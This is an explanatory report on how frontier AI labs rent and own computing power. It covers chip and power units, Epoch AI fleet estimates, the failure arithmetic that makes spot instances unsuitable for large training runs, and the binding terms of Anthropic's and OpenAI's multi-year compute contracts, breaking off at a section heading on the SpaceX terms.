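# Long-term compute reservations by frontier AI labs: pricing, scale and the security of model weights

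## How frontier labs obtain computing power

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The American labs with the most computing power, or compute, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). Their models take many thousands of specialised chips to train and even more to run for the public. Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the chips their labs use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, mostly under multi-year contracts that now total hundreds of billions of dollars. A lab that rents must put its models on machines that another company owns and often operates, so the models' security depends partly on which supplier it chooses.

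### Chips, clusters and gigawatts

An accelerator is a chip designed for the huge volume of parallel arithmetic that AI models need. The main kinds are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. One accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI.

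A single chip is far too small to train a frontier model. To build a cluster, operators put several chips in each server, fill a hall with servers and connect them with a very fast internal network. The network matters as much as the chips because, during training, each chip does its share of a calculation and must exchange results with the others before the next step can start. One slow link or dead chip can hold up thousands of others. Ten thousand chips spread over twenty cities are therefore a poor substitute for the same number in one cluster.

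A GPU-hour, the usual unit for rental prices, is the use of one GPU for one hour. It doesn't specify which GPU, and a new model may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert chips to H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100 of 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates these by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The calculation uses only the peak figure from the specification sheet, so it ignores memory, network speed and how well a lab's software uses the chip.

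The third unit, the gigawatt, measures electricity. Labs and developers use it for large deals because a site's power supply caps what the site can hold, whichever chips end up inside. Turning gigawatts into chips takes a few steps. Start with 1 GW of IT power, which means the peak draw of the chips, servers and network switches but not the cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts an Nvidia GB200, from the company's Blackwell generation, at 2,090 watts once its share of the surrounding equipment is in, and rates it at 2.53 H100-equivalents. Then:

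- 1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 2,090 watts ≈ 478,000 GPUs
- 478,000 GPUs × 2.53 ≈ 1.21 million H100-equivalents
- 478,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours ≈ 4.2 billion GPU-hours in a year

The computing power a gigawatt supports depends heavily on the chip. A gigawatt can power about 688,000 H100s, at 1,453 watts each, or enough of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to match about 754,000 H100s. It also depends on whether the gigawatt covers the whole facility or only the IT equipment. If it covers the whole facility, some of the power goes to cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI allows for a ratio of total power to IT power between 1.1 and 1.7, which would reduce the 478,000 GPUs to between 281,000 and 435,000. An estimate of computing power based only on a headline gigawatt figure can therefore be off by a factor of two or more.

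### What labs use the compute for

Labs use their chips for training, research experiments and inference. Training a model means running one very large job on one cluster, often for weeks or months. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s. Research experiments are smaller and far more numerous, since researchers test ideas on scaled-down models before using them in a full training run. Inference means running a finished model for users. Each request occupies a small group of chips for seconds or minutes and does not depend on other requests, so a lab can spread inference over many sites. But the load rises and falls with user demand, which the lab has little control over.

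The split between these uses changes from year to year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development (including training) and inference in 2025, after research and development took the larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments, not final training runs. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. A lab can move chips it controls from one use to another, which accounts for much of their value. It may not be able to do this with machines that a cloud company uses to offer the lab's models to the cloud company's own customers.

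Training produces model weights, the numbers that the process adjusts until the model performs well. The Llama model just mentioned has 405 billion of them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. To generate each word of an answer, the accelerators combine the user's text with the weights in a long series of multiplications. They can do this at a useful speed only if the weights are in their own memory or very close by, so every cluster that runs the model needs its own copy.

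A lab with several suppliers has copies of its model weights in several companies' data centers. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, matching each workload to the chip that suits it. In April 2026, Anthropic said that more than 100,000 customers used Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to AI models.

### Who sells compute, and on what terms

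The largest sellers of computing power are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have added AI chips to their general cloud businesses. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda are younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips. OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 are Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle, an older software company with a fast-growing cloud business. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and has since added several others.

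Chip companies have begun to help labs lease hardware more directly. Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google, backs a large lease of TPU systems to Anthropic. Some sellers also compete with the labs they supply. SpaceX trains its own models, yet in May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. The hyperscalers also compete with Anthropic, though they hold stakes in it and buy its products. Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale lists among its risks that such suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about Anthropic's business from its orders (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Fortune).

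The terms of sale differ mainly in who can end the arrangement and when. With on-demand capacity, the customer pays a listed hourly price and keeps the machine until it chooses to stop, but has no assurance of getting another one later. A spot instance comes from the provider's spare stock at a varying, usually lower price, and the provider can take it back at short notice, even in the middle of a job.

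A reservation removes both uncertainties. The provider sets aside named capacity for one customer over a fixed period, and the customer commits to it. Large AI contracts of this kind typically run for about five years, according to SemiAnalysis analysts cited by Epoch AI. Many include a take-or-pay clause, under which the buyer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the machines. A lease for a building or a power supply can contain the same kind of clause.

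A short-term lease covers a whole cluster, like a large reservation, but either side can end it after some months. Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX works this way. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) interprets the version of the prospectus filed on 2 November as allowing either company to end the lease on 90 days' notice, which can first be given in January 2027. Ninety days is a short time in which to replace hundreds of thousands of chips, but it is far longer than the notice a spot customer gets, which may be only minutes.

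In an equipment lease, a lab rents the machines themselves rather than a cloud service. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes Anthropic's arrangement. A company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the debt. Anthropic separately leases data centre space for the racks through Fluidstack, a cloud and data centre company, which rents it from the developers of five sites. The lab does more of the planning but has more control over what goes into the building. Anthropic calls this approach Anthropic Direct and expects it to supply a growing share of its compute.

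Anthropic still rents this computing power. In the first half of 2026, it spent $482 million on property and equipment, while its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), a trade newsletter's reading of the October prospectus.

### Who owns the chips, and how many each lab has

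Epoch AI has made the most systematic estimates of how much computing power each lab can use. Its figures include all installed and available capacity, even when it is idle.

| Lab | Median estimate, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud suppliers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
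| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud suppliers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | SpaceX |

Cloud partners own "virtually all" of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. The other three labs each use part of a parent company's fleet. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.4 million were operating. Around half of Google's AI compute served its cloud business, which rents it to customers such as Anthropic, and part of the rest went to search, advertising and other products. Meta used roughly half of its fleet for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. So OpenAI, which owns almost none of the compute it uses, may well have had more for frontier work than the AI lab at Google,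 the world's largest owner of AI chips.

The quality of the evidence varies considerably between rows. OpenAI published its own power figures of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures much as in the calculation above, using Nvidia's changing mix of chips and allowing for a 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million, which is close enough to the power-based estimate to lend it some support.

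Anthropic's figure has a weaker basis. It starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's capacity, but spending data suggest an even lower figure, since Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per unit of compute because it uses so many Trainium chips and TPUs. As a partial check, Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi together held about 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium for Anthropic, excluding anything it rented elsewhere.

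The total chip fleets of Google and Meta are fairly well established, but the shares used by their AI labs are not. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses between 32% and 67% of Google's running chips, and says its split for Meta is rough. SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest because SpaceX has disclosed chip counts for its two large sites, but the median still differs slightly between Epoch AI's September 2026 announcement (615,000) and its methodology (635,000). These estimates are too uncertain to rank the top two labs. It is much safer to conclude that OpenAI had more computing power than Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money than Anthropic during 2025.

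All of these estimates are a year old, and the fleets have grown fast since. Third parties expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That would be 4 to 7 million H100-equivalents each, depending on the chips. Spending has also grown quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that its compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, about three times the 2025 total. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. Anthropic has probably closed much of the gap with OpenAI, but its spending is an uncertain guide to how many chips it has, because it may be paying SpaceX well above the usual rate for capacity that was available immediately.

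## Why spot instances cannot carry a frontier lab's work

Spot instances are the cheapest way to rent an accelerator. Google offers discounts of up to 91% off its on-demand prices, according to Google Cloud's *Spot VMs*, and a lab that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on compute has an obvious reason to want them. The case against relying on them rests on five claims:

1. The provider can take spot capacity back at very short notice.
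2. A large training run stops when any of its machines drops out.
3. Such a run needs thousands of machines on one fast network, which spot pools do not offer.
4. People who use a finished model expect it to be available all the time.
5. The spot market is too small for a customer that measures its needs in gigawatts.

Some of these reasons are much stronger than others. Training methods published in 2025 and 2026 have weakened the claim that a run must stop when it loses instances, and much inference has no user waiting for the result.

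### How much notice a spot customer gets

Amazon's AWS gives two minutes' warning before it stops or terminates a spot instance, according to *Spot Instance interruption notices*. If the customer has chosen hibernation, it begins immediately. Google by default sends its notice and shutdown signal together, then gives the machine up to 30 seconds before forcing it off. Customers can request 120 seconds between the notice and the signal, a feature still in preview. Microsoft's Azure gives 30 seconds' warning, according to *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines*.

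Even these warnings are not guaranteed. AWS and Microsoft send them on a best-effort basis, and Google describes its 30-second shutdown period as best-effort too. Google and Microsoft also exclude spot machines from their service-level agreements, which promise customers a certain level of uptime.

Providers mostly withdraw spot machines because they want the capacity for someone else. AWS's *Spot Instance interruptions* also lists host maintenance, the retirement of old hardware and a spot price above the customer's chosen maximum. Maintenance matters more for GPUs than for ordinary servers. Google gives an hour's notice before maintenance on a standard machine with GPUs, but it stops a spot machine with GPUs without that notice and does not restart it automatically.

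How often a cloud provider reclaims spot machines depends on the day and the location. Google calls the probability "generally low" but warns that it varies between zones. Microsoft shows customers an hourly eviction rate for each machine type and region, based on the previous seven days. In Microsoft's example, a rate of 10% means a one in ten chance of losing the machine within the next hour.

Two minutes' warning can be enough to save a job's progress, so a spot withdrawal is not necessarily a disaster. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running, separates planned interruptions, which are known in advance, from unexpected ones that crash the job. A spot withdrawal falls between the two because the customer usually gets a warning, but too late to arrange a replacement. The harm therefore depends on how losing one machine affects the rest of the job.

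### The arithmetic of a lost machine

In synchronous training, all the chips must exchange results before any of them can start the next step, so one failed GPU stops the whole job. Operators regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state. After a failure, they replace the broken machine and restart the whole job from the last checkpoint.

Meta's training of Llama 3 405B is the best-known record of how often this happens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them. The other 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Taking the cluster as 16,384 GPUs, the rate scales like this:

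- 54 days × 24 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 3.1 hours between unexpected interruptions
- 3.1 hours × 16,384 GPUs ≈ 50,700 GPU-hours per interruption, or one per GPU every 5.8 years
- 50,700 GPU-hours ÷ 100,000 GPUs ≈ 30 minutes between interruptions

So hardware that fails once in nearly six years would still stop a 100,000-GPU job twice an hour. Two newer figures from Meta fall on either side of that rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a job of about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that would mean one interruption every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. But the paper's own estimate for a job of that size is one every 18 minutes, so simply scaling up the rate from smaller jobs may underestimate how often very large ones are interrupted.

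Frequent checkpoints limit the work lost in a failure, but each takes time to write. If writing a checkpoint takes time δ and the interval between checkpoints is T, the job spends a share δ/T of its time saving. A failure occurs, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so if the mean time between failures is M, the job also spends a share T/(2M) repeating lost work. Young's formula, a 1974 approximation, gives the interval that minimizes the total as T = √(2δM). The job then loses a share √(2δ/M) of its time.

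The table below assumes that a checkpoint takes 30 seconds. The last two rows add spot withdrawals to the hardware failures, at rates well under Microsoft's example of 10% an hour. At eight GPUs per machine, 100,000 GPUs require 12,500 machines, and losing any one of them can stop the job.

| Job | Mean time between stops | Best checkpoint interval | Time lost to saving and repeating work |
|---|---|---|---|
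| 16,384 GPUs, hardware failures only | 3.1 hours | 13.6 minutes | 7% |
| 100,000 GPUs, hardware failures only | 30 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 18% |
| 100,000 GPUs, plus 0.1% of machines withdrawn each hour | 4.1 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 49% |
| 100,000 GPUs, plus 1% of machines withdrawn each hour | 28 seconds | None that works | All of it |

These losses leave out the restart, which is worse. Salpekar and colleagues found that a synchronous restart takes up to 10 minutes at about 100,000 GPUs, even after extensive engineering to shorten it. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds at 98,000. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart, the job trains for 8 minutes in 18, or 44% of the time, before counting repeated work. If the provider withdrew 0.1% of the machines each hour, it would usually take another machine before the restart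 had finished.

Even if each spot machine ran for about 264 days on average before the provider took it back, these withdrawals would double the number of stops caused by hardware failures alone.

The calculation treats withdrawals as independent, but providers often reclaim many machines together. This means fewer stops than the table implies, though each one takes out more of the cluster. The two-minute warning also lets a job save its state first, so it repeats less work, but the restart takes just as long.

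Spot instances can work for small jobs. A job on 1,024 GPUs uses 128 machines, and if 1% of machines were withdrawn each hour, it would lose one about every 47 minutes. That is tolerable if the job restarts quickly, especially at a deep discount. Many of a lab's research experiments could run this way.

### Training runs that do not stop

The worst rows of the table apply only if losing one machine stops the whole job. Engineers have made a lot of progress on preventing this since Llama 3.

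Some of the progress comes from repairing synchronous jobs faster. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on useful training because a system quickly found and removed faulty machines. The figure for Meta's 32,000-GPU job was 95–97%. At 100,000 GPUs this approach reaches its limit, because failures come more often and each restart takes longer.

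Salpekar and colleagues instead divided the job among 12 groups of 8,192 H100s, about 98,000 in total, spread over four buildings. Each group trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the groups combine their results after every step. When a GPU fails, its group goes offline, restarts and copies the current state from a healthy group while the other 11 continue training. In its first step back, the group contributes a change of zero, and it matches the others once the results are combined.

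They estimate that this raises effective training time from 44% to 80%. The evidence is one short test at full scale, plus smaller experiments on 256 GPUs that found no significant harm to the finished model. The 80% figure also relies on two software fixes that the team had not yet retested at full scale. In the full-scale test, training stalled for about three minutes when a group failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. With those delays, the same calculation gives about 72%.

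Either result is a big improvement for hardware failures but isn't nearly enough for spot instances. If the provider withdrew 0.1% of the machines each hour, the job would lose about 12 an hour. At three minutes per loss, it would be stopped for about 37 minutes of every hour. The provider's warning might save the minute spent detecting each failure, which would cut the downtime to about 25 minutes.

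Another approach, described in *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives each group of machines redundant pieces of the other groups' data, so the remaining machines can make up for a missing one within the same step. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this cut training time by 40–50% compared with ordinary replication. But it requires two to three times as much computation, which would offset a large part of any spot discount.

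The most serious challenge comes from Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training method that doesn't require groups to stay in step. Each group, or learner, trains its own copy of the model at its own pace. The system divides the weights into 24 fragments and, at every step, merges one fragment across whichever learners are ready. A separate program on ordinary processors does the merging. It can proceed with a single learner, but waits briefly for others if there is time. A learner that drops out picks up the current weights when it returns.

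The researchers tested training with separate learners by simulating failures, assuming that each chip fails once a year, nearly six times the rate in Llama 3's training. With 150,000 chips, a conventional job that had to restart in full after a failure did useful work 72% of the time. One that could continue on fewer chips reached 88%, and a job with eight separate learners reached 98%. With 1.2 million chips, the figures were 27%, 58% and 88%. The trained models scored about the same on text and image tests whichever method the researchers used.

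At 1.2 million chips, a failure occurs every 26 seconds. This is almost the same rate as in the last row of the table above, where spot withdrawals made conventional training on 100,000 GPUs impossible. In theory, then, a run could continue even if the spot market withdrew 1% of the run's machines every hour.

There are good reasons not to take that too literally. Douillard and colleagues assumed that the system could reorganise itself within tens of seconds, whereas Meta's system took minutes. They used only about a thousand real chips, and their largest model had 9 billion parameters (individual weights), compared with several trillion in Meta's full-scale test. When they added interruptible capacity to a run, they kept four learners permanently available while up to 12 more came and went on a simulated day-night cycle, so the run never depended on interruptible machines alone. For the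 same total computation, it finished in 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% for conventional training with the same extra chips.

A large training run no longer necessarily has to stop when a machine drops out. Synchronous runs generally still do, and frontier labs publish too little about their methods for outsiders to know how far they have moved away from synchronous training.

### The network between the machines

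Even a training method that tolerates missing machines needs the remaining ones to be close together. Compared with a message between GPUs in the same rack, a message on Meta's network takes seven times as long between racks, 15 times as long between zones of the same building, and 30 times as long between buildings. The links between zones and between buildings can carry only about a third of what the machines could send at full speed. Meta therefore keeps each group of 8,192 GPUs within one building and lets only the exchange between groups cross the slower links.

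Spot capacity comes in scattered pieces. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *RLBoost* how free GPUs often sit in machines that other jobs partly occupy, and how the free machines are spread across different racks. In the hardware they rented for their experiments, the reserved machines had eight H100s and five network connections of 200 gigabits per second each. They modelled their spot machines on a two-GPU type, because small machines are easier to get, and these had a single connection of 50 gigabits per second, which gave them a fifth of the reserved machines' bandwidth per GPU.

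According to Google Cloud's *Choose a consumption option*, Google places reserved machines close together, which it calls dense placement, but does this for spot machines only if suitable ones are free. Google does not sell its A4X and A4X Max machines, which hold Nvidia's rack-scale Blackwell chips, as spot.

Decoupled DiLoCo lets a training run spread across regions, because its learners need about a hundredth of the bandwidth between them that conventional training uses. But the chips inside each learner still train conventionally, so each learner needs its own cluster. If a run on 100,000 chips is split into eight learners, it needs eight clusters of 12,500 chips, and if it is split into 16, it needs 16 clusters of 6,250. A spot pool would have to offer thousands of neighbouring machines at once and keep them together long enough to be useful.

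### Users, batch jobs and rollouts

A deployed model is easier to run on interruptible machines than a training job is, because losing a machine affects only the requests on that machine. Google lists online inference among the workloads suited to spot instances, but it recommends reservations for foundation models that need several machines at once.

Spot machines are hard for a lab to rely on because its users all need service at the same time. If a provider reclaims many of them during a busy hour, the lab has to find replacements and load the weights onto them while requests pile up. The spot pool shrinks as other customers' demand grows, and that demand may well peak in the same working hours as demand for the lab's model. A lab can sensibly use spot machines for extra capacity if it has enough firm capacity to keep the service going without them. They are much better suited to work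 that nobody is waiting for, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight.

Labs could make more use of spot instances in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The model writes answers, called rollouts, to many problems, a program or another model scores them, and a training step adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. In a conventional setup that Wu and colleagues measured, writing rollouts took up to 73% of the time. The machines that write them don't need to communicate with each other, so scattered spot instances can do this work.

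The RLBoost system keeps the training step on a reserved cluster and uses spot machines to write most of the answers. The reserved cluster writes some answers too at the start of each round, so that it isn't idle while the spot machines load the new weights. A central manager collects every token (a word or piece of a word) as soon as a machine produces it. If the provider takes a machine back, another one continues the answer from the last token. When three of six machines writing answers were lost 200 seconds into a round, continuing their answers caused 76% less delay than restarting them.

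Wu and colleagues tested RLBoost on models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with 8 or 16 reserved H100s. They replayed a record of real spot availability on ordinary rented machines, so that every test faced the same withdrawals. Compared with using the reserved cluster alone:

| Model size | Training throughput | Tokens trained per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.66 times | 34% more |
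| 14 billion parameters | 1.97 times | 49% more |
| 32 billion parameters | 1.51 times | 28% more |

For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gain in tokens per dollar fell from 53% when spot machines were plentiful to 37% when the provider withdrew them often.

The savings from spot GPUs also depend on the kind of model. *Spotlight* (2026), which puts spot GPUs at 71.5% below the reserved price, studies models that generate images. Their rollouts all finish at about the same time, so the spot machines sit idle during the training step, which wastes much of the discount. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) applies a similar division of labour to ordinary hardware failures. Its system restarts only the part of the job that failed and keeps the rollouts already written.

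RLBoost still needs a reserved cluster, which it uses for every training step. Its experiments were also tiny by frontier standards. A large lab would have to send fresh copies of its weights to a changing set of machines after every round, which would create both networking and security problems.

### How much a lab could get without a long contract

No public figure exists for the total number of GPUs on the spot market, so whether it is too small for a frontier lab can only be tested indirectly. One gigawatt of IT power runs about 478,000 Nvidia GB200s. If 5% of a cloud company's chips were idle at any time (an assumed figure), it would need nearly 10 million GB200s in total to supply that gigawatt from idle chips. Google's entire fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 2 million GB200s.

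A customer of that size would also change the spot market. Spot prices are low because nobody else wants the capacity at that moment. If a lab took all of it every day, the provider would have a steady buyer and little reason to keep offering the discount.

Cloud providers also sell options between spot instances and long contracts. AWS offers Capacity Blocks, which are short reservations booked in advance. AWS doesn't take the machines back early, and it places those within a block close together on a fast network. Customers can book up to eight weeks ahead and cannot cancel, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. Reservations last one to 14 days, or whole weeks up to 182 days, and the price stays fixed after booking, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. Google sells a similar product called calendar mode and a looser one called Flex-start.

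| Product | Longest term | Size limit | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Capacity Blocks | 182 days | 64 machines per block, 256 per organisation on any date | Close together |
| Google calendar mode | 90 days | 80 machines | Close together |
| Google Flex-start | 7 days | What is available | Close together if possible |
| Google spot | None, but Google can withdraw it | What is available | Depends on what is free |

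These blocks solve the problems of sudden withdrawal and slow networks, but they are small. A 64-machine block holds 512 GPUs or 1,024 Trainium chips, according to AWS. At eight GPUs per machine, the limit for a whole organisation is 2,048 GPUs. Training Llama 3 405B took eight times that many in 2024, and a gigawatt site holds more than 200 times as many. Blocks are useful for fine-tuning and research experiments, and AWS recommends them for work that lasts days or weeks.

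The limits apply to a self-service product and don't measure how many chips AWS has free. A large lab could presumably negotiate for more, but it would then be negotiating a private contract for a large cluster, which is how labs already get their compute. Google's standard route for pre-training works the same way. The customer reserves any number of machines through its account team, and must also buy a commitment if the reservation lasts a year or longer.

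### A cluster on 90 days' notice

Either company can end Anthropic's lease of SpaceX's clusters on 90 days' notice after an initial period, so the lease is hard to classify as either a spot or a long contract.

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 has almost nothing in common with spot instances, despite its short notice period of 90 days. Anthropic gets the whole cluster, and SpaceX cannot withdraw individual machines during a job. The 54-day stretch of Llama 3 training that Meta recorded would fit inside the notice period with five weeks to spare. A lab could train a frontier model and serve users on such a lease without any of the new fault-tolerant methods.

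A frontier lab needs large clusters that stay in place throughout a training run, and enough guaranteed capacity to keep its models available. Spot instances cannot meet either need today, though they can run small experiments, batch jobs and many reinforcement learning rollouts. But a lease with three months' notice meets both needs, so the interruptions and networking of spot instances do not explain why labs sign contracts for five years or more.

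Scarcity is the better explanation for the lease's short term. When the US securities regulator asked about the lease, SpaceX replied that it could easily find other customers for the capacity because frontier compute was in short supply. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). In that market, SpaceX could ask for an early exit with little risk, while a lab that lost its cluster would struggle to replace it.

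## What the labs have committed to pay, and how much of it is binding

Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's clusters, but it could leave by the end of May 2027 after paying only a fraction of that. It has also committed to pay Amazon at least $110.0 billion, even if it does not use the machines. Both agreements are reported as deals, and many published totals add them together.

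Anthropic had to describe its main contracts when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October, left the total blank. Amendments on 2 and 10 November added the total and changed some other figures, so some figures depend on which version is cited.

### Five kinds of commitment

The word "deal" can refer to any of these:

- A minimum is the sum the lab owes under a take-or-pay clause.
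- A cancellable commitment binds both sides for a first period, after which one or both can leave with notice.
- A conditional commitment takes effect only if something else happens, such as the supplier raising the money to build.
- An option or ceiling sets the most the lab may buy. The words "up to" usually mark one.
- A statement of intent, such as a letter of intent or a term sheet, records a plan that the parties have yet to turn into a contract.

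The types of commitment differ in what the lab would owe if it stopped using the supplier's machines tomorrow. With a minimum, it would still owe the whole unpaid balance. With a cancellable commitment, it would owe rent until the notice period ended. With a conditional commitment, it would owe nothing unless the condition was met, and then it might owe the full amount. With an option or a statement of intent, it would owe nothing beyond what it had already ordered.

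Some contracts combine several of these terms. SpaceX's contract has a ceiling and a cancellation clause, and Microsoft's has a minimum that shrinks if Microsoft fails to deliver.

| Lab and supplier | Amount | What it buys | Term | Way out | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic – Google | At least $121.3 billion | Google Cloud, including TPUs | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach by Google that it fails to fix | Minimum |
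| Anthropic – Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | AWS, including Trainium | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon that it fails to fix | Minimum |
| Anthropic – Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Azure | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Breach by Microsoft, or any block of capacity it hasn't delivered | Minimum |
| Anthropic – SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia GPUs | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice from January and March 2027 | Cancellable, with a ceiling |
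| Anthropic – Google and others | $125–150 billion (estimate) | More TPU capacity | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery, price and deployment | Conditional |
| Anthropic – AMD | Not stated | Up to 2 GW of MI450 GPUs | Not stated | Depends on price, financing and capacity terms | Conditional, with a ceiling |
| Anthropic – Nscale | About $45 billion | About 460 MW in West Virginia | Six years | Depends on Nscale's financing | Conditional |
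| Anthropic – Lambda | About $35 billion | A site in Texas | Not stated | Ends if Lambda fails to secure its lease | Conditional |
| Anthropic – Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Cloud capacity | Seven years | Not stated | Unclear |
| OpenAI – Oracle | Over $300 billion | 4.5 GW | About five years | Not stated | Contract, exit terms private |
| OpenAI – Microsoft | $250 billion | Azure | Not stated | Not stated | Contract, exit terms private |
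| OpenAI – AWS | $138 billion | Nvidia GPUs and Trainium | Seven to eight years | Not stated | Contract, exit terms private |
| OpenAI – CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Nvidia GPUs | About five years | Not stated | Take-or-pay, with a ceiling |
| OpenAI – AMD | Not stated | 6 GW of GPUs | From late 2026 | Not stated | Contract, later stages unclear |
| OpenAI – Broadcom | Not stated | 10 GW of custom chips | To 2029 | No contract needed to leave | Term sheet |
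| OpenAI – Nvidia | Not stated | At least 10 GW | From late 2026 | No contract needed to leave | Letter of intent |

The Anthropic entries are based on its October and November 2026 filings and on press reports. The OpenAI entries are the terms the companies announced between March 2025 and February 2026, so they show what OpenAI signed and may not match what it owes at the end of 2026.

### The minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft

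Anthropic's minimum commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft total $276.2 billion in the 2 November version of its IPO filing. That is about 31% of everything it had signed for, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Rijo (2026) calculated in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* that the total had been $269.4 billion a week earlier. The increase came entirely from the Google contract, which Anthropic signed in March 2026 and amended through October. Its minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

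Under the Google and Amazon contracts, if Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. This is called a shortfall payment, or true-up. If Anthropic had bought only $90 billion of services from Amazon by the time the contract ended in April 2036, for example, it would owe another $20 billion. Cutting its use of AWS would therefore save Anthropic almost nothing unless its spending was already above the minimum.

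The minimum payments average about $16.5 billion a year to Google, $11.0 billion to Amazon and $6.7 billion to Microsoft over the length of each contract. Actual payments will vary from year to year, because the cloud providers can charge for capacity only as they deliver it.

According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, so Anthropic would still be bound if demand for Claude fell.

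Under its contract with Microsoft, Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. This could matter because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. No public information connects those delays to Anthropic's order.

Announced amounts can be much higher or lower than the minimum commitment. In November 2025, Anthropic and Microsoft announced a partnership in which Anthropic would buy $30 billion of compute and could contract for up to one gigawatt more, according to w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 45 billion AI compute deal with Nscale*. The filed minimum is 50% higher. Anthropic may have turned part of that extra gigawatt into a firm order, or the companies may have changed the price or the term.

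The October filing gave a minimum Google Cloud commitment of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years, less than the $200 billion over five years in an earlier press report. Zinner does not call the earlier report wrong, because the two figures may cover different agreements. The later TPU capacity, which Anthropic reports separately, could account for some of the difference.

### How the SpaceX terms changed

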